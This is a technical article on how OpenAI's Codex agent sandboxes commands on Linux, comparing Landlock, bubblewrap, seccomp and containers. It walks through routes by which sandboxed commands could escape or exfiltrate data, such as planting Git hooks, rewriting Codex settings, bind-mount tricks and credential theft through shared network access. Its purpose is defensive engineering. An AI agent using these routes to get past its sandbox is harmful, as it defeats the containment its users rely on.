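Seccomp is the most dependable part of the sandbox because few kernels are built without filter support, and container profiles normally let a process add its own filters. On a kernel without filter support, the command does not run.

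### Should the container be the sandbox?

OpenAI's advice for containers has hardly changed since Codex relied on Landlock. *Platform sandboxing details*, from that period, warns that the sandbox may not work if the host or container does not support Landlock and seccomp. It recommends configuring the container to provide the guarantees the user wants, then running Codex with `danger-full-access`. The May 2026 documentation recommends the same, but lists namespaces, setuid `bwrap` and seccomp as the operations a container may block.

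A container can limit more than Codex's sandbox does, since its boundary also applies to Codex itself and to any MCP servers that run inside it. Commands can read only what the container holds, so they can't read Ana's private keys unless she mounts them. Nesting Codex's sandbox inside the container can also weaken the container's boundary, because the user may have to grant `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` or loosen the profile to let bubblewrap run inside Docker.

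Docker's own product takes this approach. Docker's *Codex* describes a sandbox that the user starts with `sbx run codex`, where Codex runs without approval prompts by default. Only the project's Codex settings apply inside it, not the user's own settings on the host. Browser sign-in happens on the host, which stores the resulting tokens in its keychain.

The main argument against relying on the container is that it doesn't separate Codex's network access from that of the commands it runs. Codex's own sandbox keeps commands offline while the agent connects to the model. In a container with `danger-full-access`, a malicious test script can use any connection that Codex can. A firewall can restrict connections to listed sites, but it has to allow the service that Codex itself uses. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials,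 and limits this pattern to trusted repositories.

The container also does not protect `.git`. If Ana mounts her project from the host, a command can add a Git hook that runs with her full permissions the next time she commits outside the container.

The argument for the container therefore holds under certain conditions:

- The container mounts the project and little else. It must not contain Docker's control socket.
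- It runs without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` and with its seccomp profile on.
- A firewall limits outgoing traffic. OpenAI's example for *Dev Containers*, which are containers that an editor opens as a workspace, includes one with a list of allowed sites, but calls it a starting point that needs further protection against manipulated DNS answers.
- The credentials inside have few permissions, and the user can revoke them.
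- The user trusts the repository and checks `.git` before working with it on the host.

OpenAI's example also installs bubblewrap, so that Codex can keep its own sandbox if the container grants the necessary capabilities. If it does, using both the container and the sandbox is better, because commands stay offline while Codex is connected.

In an ordinary Docker container, legacy Landlock mode may be a third choice. It needs no namespaces, so it can run under Docker's default profile and keep commands offline through the seccomp filter. OpenAI objects to switching to it globally, which also breaks policies that route traffic through the proxy or set finer file limits, but OpenAI is comparing Landlock with a working bubblewrap. Where bubblewrap cannot start, the alternative is `danger-full-access`, which is clearly less strict than legacy mode. Users should first check that their release still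 has the option by running `codex -c features.use_legacy_landlock=true sandbox linux -- true`.

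## Why did Codex replace Landlock with bubblewrap for file rules?

OpenAI wanted to let commands change everything in a project except a few sensitive directories. Landlock rules cannot make that exception, so Codex uses bubblewrap, which can mount those directories read-only.

### The exception Landlock cannot make

Suppose Ana's project contains the following:

```
/home/ana/project
├── .codex/config.toml
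├── .git/hooks/
├── package.json
└── src/main.py
```

`npm install` needs to create files in the top folder, and an editor needs to change `main.py`. But no command should be able to add a script to `.git/hooks`, because Git would later run it outside the sandbox with Ana's full permissions.

In legacy Landlock mode, the rule that allows writing beneath `/home/ana/project` also covers `.git/hooks`. An extra rule on `.git` could not remove that access, because Landlock rules can only add rights.

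Replacing the project's rule with one for each entry that commands may change, here `src` and `package.json`, protects `.git` but breaks ordinary work, because commands can no longer create files directly in the project folder. Creating a file requires a right on the folder that will contain it, and the project folder no longer has a rule. The helper cannot add a rule for `package-lock.json` in advance, because a rule refers to a file or directory through an open descriptor, and the file does not exist yet.

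| Operation | Wanted | Rule on `project` | Rules on `src` and `package.json` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change `src/main.py` | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Create `package-lock.json` | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Add a script to `.git/hooks` | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

Stacking more Landlock rulesets does not protect `.git`. For a command to create and write a new file directly in the project folder, every layer must allow it. The new file has no rule of its own, so each layer needs a rule that grants those rights on the project folder or a directory above it. That rule also covers `.git`, so the command can write there too.

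Landlock works best when everything in a directory needs the same rights. Salaün recommends arranging rules that way, but acknowledges that this "depends on data organization, which might not be controlled by developers". Git determines the layout here and puts its hooks inside the folder that build tools write to.

Git can also keep its data elsewhere and record the location in a `.git` file in the project. This wouldn't solve the problem, because a command that can rewrite the file can point Git to a different repository with different hooks.

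### From bind mounts to bubblewrap

| Date | Pull request | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2025 | 1765 | Codex makes `.git` read-only on macOS |
| 14 January 2026 | 9112 | On Linux, the helper adds read-only bind mounts before Landlock |
| 14 January 2026 | 9250 | The helper uses Landlock alone where the system denies user namespaces |
| 15 January 2026 | 9300 | The helper stops making the mounts |
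| 2 February 2026 | 10413 | OpenAI copies bubblewrap's source code into the repository |
| 4 February 2026 | 9938 | Users can turn bubblewrap on |
| 11 March 2026 | 13996 | Bubblewrap becomes the default |

macOS got the protection first because Seatbelt, its built-in sandbox, accepts exceptions. OpenAI changed Codex's list of writable roots so that each root could have its own read-only subfolders, and planned a similar change for Landlock. That change came five months later, in pull request 9112, where OpenAI (2026) explained that Landlock alone cannot protect `.git` when the top folder of the repository is writable.

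The new code in the helper worked like this:

1. It created a user namespace and a mount namespace, so that its mounts would affect only the command.
2. It mapped Ana's user and group IDs into the user namespace where necessary.
3. It made the existing mounts private, which keeps later changes from spreading to the rest of the system.
4. It bind-mounted each protected directory and made that mount read-only.
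5. It installed the seccomp filter and enforced the Landlock ruleset, as before.

Landlock would still have allowed a write to `.git/hooks`, but the read-only mount would have refused it.

The helper's own mount code caused problems within hours. Pull request 9234 corrected the ID mapping, because the helper had to read the user's IDs before it entered the new namespace. Pull request 9250 then handled systems that blocked the namespace. After that fix, the same settings protected `.git` on some machines but not others, and Codex did not tell the user. Pull request 9300 removed the mount step about 25 hours after 9112 had added it. OpenAI gave no reason in that pull request, but two repairs in one day suggest that the code was not ready.

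Bubblewrap uses the same kernel features, and its developers had already worked through many of these details. OpenAI first compiled its source code into the helper, then connected it to the sandbox as an option. In pull request 9938, OpenAI said that bubblewrap offered a more uniform way to isolate files and allowed read-only directories inside writable roots. When announcing it in Codex's menu of experimental features, OpenAI called its controls stronger than "Landlock alone".

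Five weeks later, OpenAI made bubblewrap the default and replaced the old switch in the feature list with `use_legacy_landlock`, which was marked "stable" and turned off.

### How bubblewrap makes exceptions

For Ana's project, the helper passes bubblewrap options that amount to these, in this order:

```
--ro-bind / /
--bind /home/ana/project /home/ana/project
--ro-bind /home/ana/project/.git /home/ana/project/.git
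--ro-bind /home/ana/project/.codex /home/ana/project/.codex
```

The first line makes the whole file tree read-only. The second puts a writable mount over the project, and the other two put read-only mounts over the protected directories. When a command writes to a file, the kernel checks only the mount through which the command reached the file. The command can therefore create `package-lock.json`, which is on the writable mount, but not a new hook, which is on a read-only one.

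Landlock combines the rights from every directory above a file, whereas with bubblewrap's mounts, the nearest mount point determines access. Mounts therefore let a policy switch between writable and read-only any number of times down the directory tree. For example, OpenAI (2026) describes a policy in pull request 14173, of 12 March, that makes `/code` writable but keeps `/code/.git` read-only. The policy also hides `/code/secrets` but lets commands write in `/code/secrets/tmp`.

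The helper must apply the entries from the broadest path to the narrowest, because a later mount covers everything beneath it. Before this pull request, Codex on Linux could lose an exception if it applied the mounts in the wrong order.

To hide a directory, the helper mounts an empty, read-only one over it. To hide a file, it mounts a read-only stand-in over it. The empty directory over `secrets` also hides `secrets/tmp`, so the helper has no folder to mount on when reopening it. Pull request 14514 made the helper recreate that folder inside the empty directory before mounting the real one there.

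If a project has no `.codex` directory, a command could create one with its own settings. In the March version, the helper prevents this by mounting `/dev/null` at the missing path, according to OpenAI. OpenAI later kept this protection for `.codex` but removed it for a missing `.git` or `.agents`. A command can then run `git init` in a new folder, but it can also write hooks in the repository it creates.

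A policy can also hide files by pattern, such as `**/*.env`. According to OpenAI, the helper searches for matching files before it starts the command and masks each one. This has the same weakness as listing a project's folders for Landlock: if another program creates a new `.env` file in the project while the command is running, the command can read it because the search has already finished. If users limit the search depth, matching files below that depth also remain readable. If the search fails with an error, the helper does not start the command.

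### Limits on reading

Until February 2026, Codex's policy format could not limit which files a command could read. Pull request 11387, dated 11 February, added a list of readable directories and a setting for including the usual system directories. Full read access remained the default. Codex could enforce restricted read access on macOS, but on Linux it returned an error instead of running the command with more access than the policy allowed.

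On 27 February, pull request 12369 added support in bubblewrap mode for policies that limit which directories a command can read. For these policies, the helper starts from an empty file tree instead of a read-only copy of the real one. It then mounts the listed directories and, if the policy includes them, system paths such as `/usr`, `/etc` and the library folders. Legacy Landlock mode still returned an error for these policies.

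Codex could have used Landlock to limit reads to chosen directories by replacing its read rule on `/` with several narrower ones. But Landlock cannot express a policy that allows reading everywhere except in, say, `/home/ana/.ssh`. This policy is often more practical, because build tools read files from many places and a user may not know them all. With bubblewrap, a user can block that one path by setting it to `"none"` and leave the rest readable.

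On 24 April, pull request 19449 removed partial read access from the older policy format, leaving it only in the newer one. The older format's `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes now always grant full read access.

### A separate network

Bubblewrap can also give a command its own network namespace. Pull request 11113 added this on 10 February for policies that block the network and do not use a proxy. The new namespace has no route to the machine's network cards.

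The seccomp filter still runs, but it must list every system call that could open a connection, and until 6 February it omitted the `io_uring` calls. In a separate network namespace, a new connection made through an omitted call still couldn't reach the outside network.

The network namespace also separates the command from abstract Unix sockets outside the sandbox, since each of these belongs to a network namespace. Unix sockets with a filesystem path remain reachable across namespaces, so Codex relies on the seccomp filter for those.

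The network protection that came with bubblewrap does not depend on read-only mounts. Landlock blocks mounting but lets a process create a network namespace, so OpenAI could have combined a network namespace with Landlock file rules. That setup would still need user namespaces, so it would lose one of Landlock's main advantages, which is working without them.

### What legacy mode refuses

Even with legacy mode on, Codex uses Landlock only for policies that the older format can express. According to the April README, Codex works out the actual paths from the current working directory, then checks whether the newer policy has the same effect as its older equivalent. If not, Codex still runs the command under bubblewrap.

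These policies do not work with Landlock in Codex:

- **Exceptions inside a writable directory.** If a caller forces the helper to use Landlock for one, it stops with an error, as pull request 14173 specifies.
- **Limits on reading.** The helper refuses these too, even where a Landlock ruleset could enforce them.
- **Proxy-only network access.** The proxy needs the separate network namespace, so Codex offers it only with bubblewrap.

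Refusing is safer than approximating the policy. If the helper dropped the exception for `secrets` and kept the write rule on `/code`, the command would gain access the user had denied.

The helper accepts ordinary `workspace-write` in legacy mode because the older format can express it, even though Landlock cannot keep `.git` read-only. OpenAI's README refers to "Legacy Landlock + mount protections", which suggests that mounts protect `.git` instead. However, pull request 9300 left the January mount code unused, and the helper's history up to 17 March shows no change that turned it back on, so commands in legacy mode can probably change `.git`.

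OpenAI has continued to retire the older format. For version 0.170.0 (18 November 2026), Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the removal of the old policy's setter from the configuration code, along with a test that includes the bundled bubblewrap.

### Why bubblewrap cannot start under Landlock

Landlock's ban on `mount` and `pivot_root` keeps a command from getting around its file rules. If a command could bind-mount `/home/ana` at `/home/ana/project/home`, it could write to `.bashrc` through the new path, because the project's rule would allow writes there.

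Bubblewrap needs `mount` to build the new file tree and `pivot_root` to make it the command's `/`. If the helper enforced its Landlock ruleset first, bubblewrap would fail at its first mount, because Landlock would block both calls despite the administrator-like powers of a user namespace.

The ban also applies if the restriction comes from outside Codex. If Ana starts Codex inside another sandbox that uses Landlock for files, as the agent sandbox Nono does on Linux, the helper inherits the restriction. By default, bubblewrap should then fail and no sandboxed command will run. Legacy mode can still work because the helper only adds another Landlock layer.

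Codex could set up its mounts first and enforce Landlock afterwards, as pull request 9112 did. Today it could do this in the inner helper, which bubblewrap starts once the mounts are ready. It doesn't, so `use_legacy_landlock` selects either Landlock or bubblewrap for file rules. Adding Codex's current Landlock ruleset after the mounts would mostly repeat the mounts' limits on writing, though it could block writes that a mistake in the mount layout allowed.

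### The case for each

Landlock needs only a kernel that supports it. It works without user namespaces and without an extra program, and it leaves the command's view of the disk unchanged. Bubblewrap builds a new view for each command, and OpenAI had to fix several faults in that view around the time of the switch:

- Git and cryptographic libraries could fail because the sandbox's `/dev` contained only `/dev/null`, and they also needed the random number device `/dev/urandom` (pull request 12081, 18 February).
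- If Ana opened her project through a symbolic link, a command could start in a directory that did not exist inside the sandbox (14849, 16 March).
- The sandbox did not start if the settings listed a writable root that was missing on that machine, which could happen to people who shared one settings file between Windows and WSL (14890, 17 March).

Landlock layers also stack easily. To restrict itself further, a test runner only has to add a Landlock ruleset, whereas with mounts it has to create more namespaces.

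Salaün objects to namespaces more generally, writing that they were not designed for access control and lack fine-grained restrictions. He adds that their complexity can cause security problems, especially if untrusted programs can manipulate them. That complexity matters for Codex because its commands can create further user namespaces and so reach more kernel code. The lack of fine-grained control matters less. A Landlock rule can let a command edit files but not delete them, while a mount is either writable or read-only, but Codex never used this precision. It gave each directory either every file right or only the three for reading.

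Bubblewrap's mounts allow exceptions and can hide files, which Landlock cannot do. Landlock can stop a command from opening a file, but the command can still look up the file's size and owner. On a read-only mount, the kernel also blocks truncation and permission changes, whichever Landlock version it supports.

The read-only exception for `.git` and `.codex` should be the deciding factor for Codex. A command that can plant a Git hook or rewrite Codex's settings can later affect what happens outside the sandbox, so a writable `.git` weakens the other file rules too. Bubblewrap is therefore the better default wherever it runs, and Landlock's advantages matter most on machines that can't run it.

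### Do newer Landlock versions change the comparison?

Landlock versions 9 to 12 add no rule that takes rights away, and Salaün's October 2026 guide mentions no plans for one.

Landlock version 10 lets a program add a "quiet" rule for a single directory, such as `.git`, even if the rule grants no access. The rule only lets the kernel leave refusals there out of its log. It doesn't block access, so if a rule on the project allows writing, a command can still write to `.git`.

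The other additions bear on different parts of the comparison:

- Version 9's limits on Unix sockets with a path cover something that a read-only mount leaves open.
- Version 10's limits on UDP ports add little, because bubblewrap's network namespace already cuts off outside servers when the network is off.
- Version 11's no_new_privs option makes no difference to file access.
- Version 12's limits on namespaces partly answer Salaün's own objection, because a sandbox could use namespaces to build its file tree and then deny them to the command.

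These versions make Landlock more useful alongside bubblewrap, but even on a kernel that supports all twelve, Codex would need a mount to keep `.git` read-only inside a writable project.
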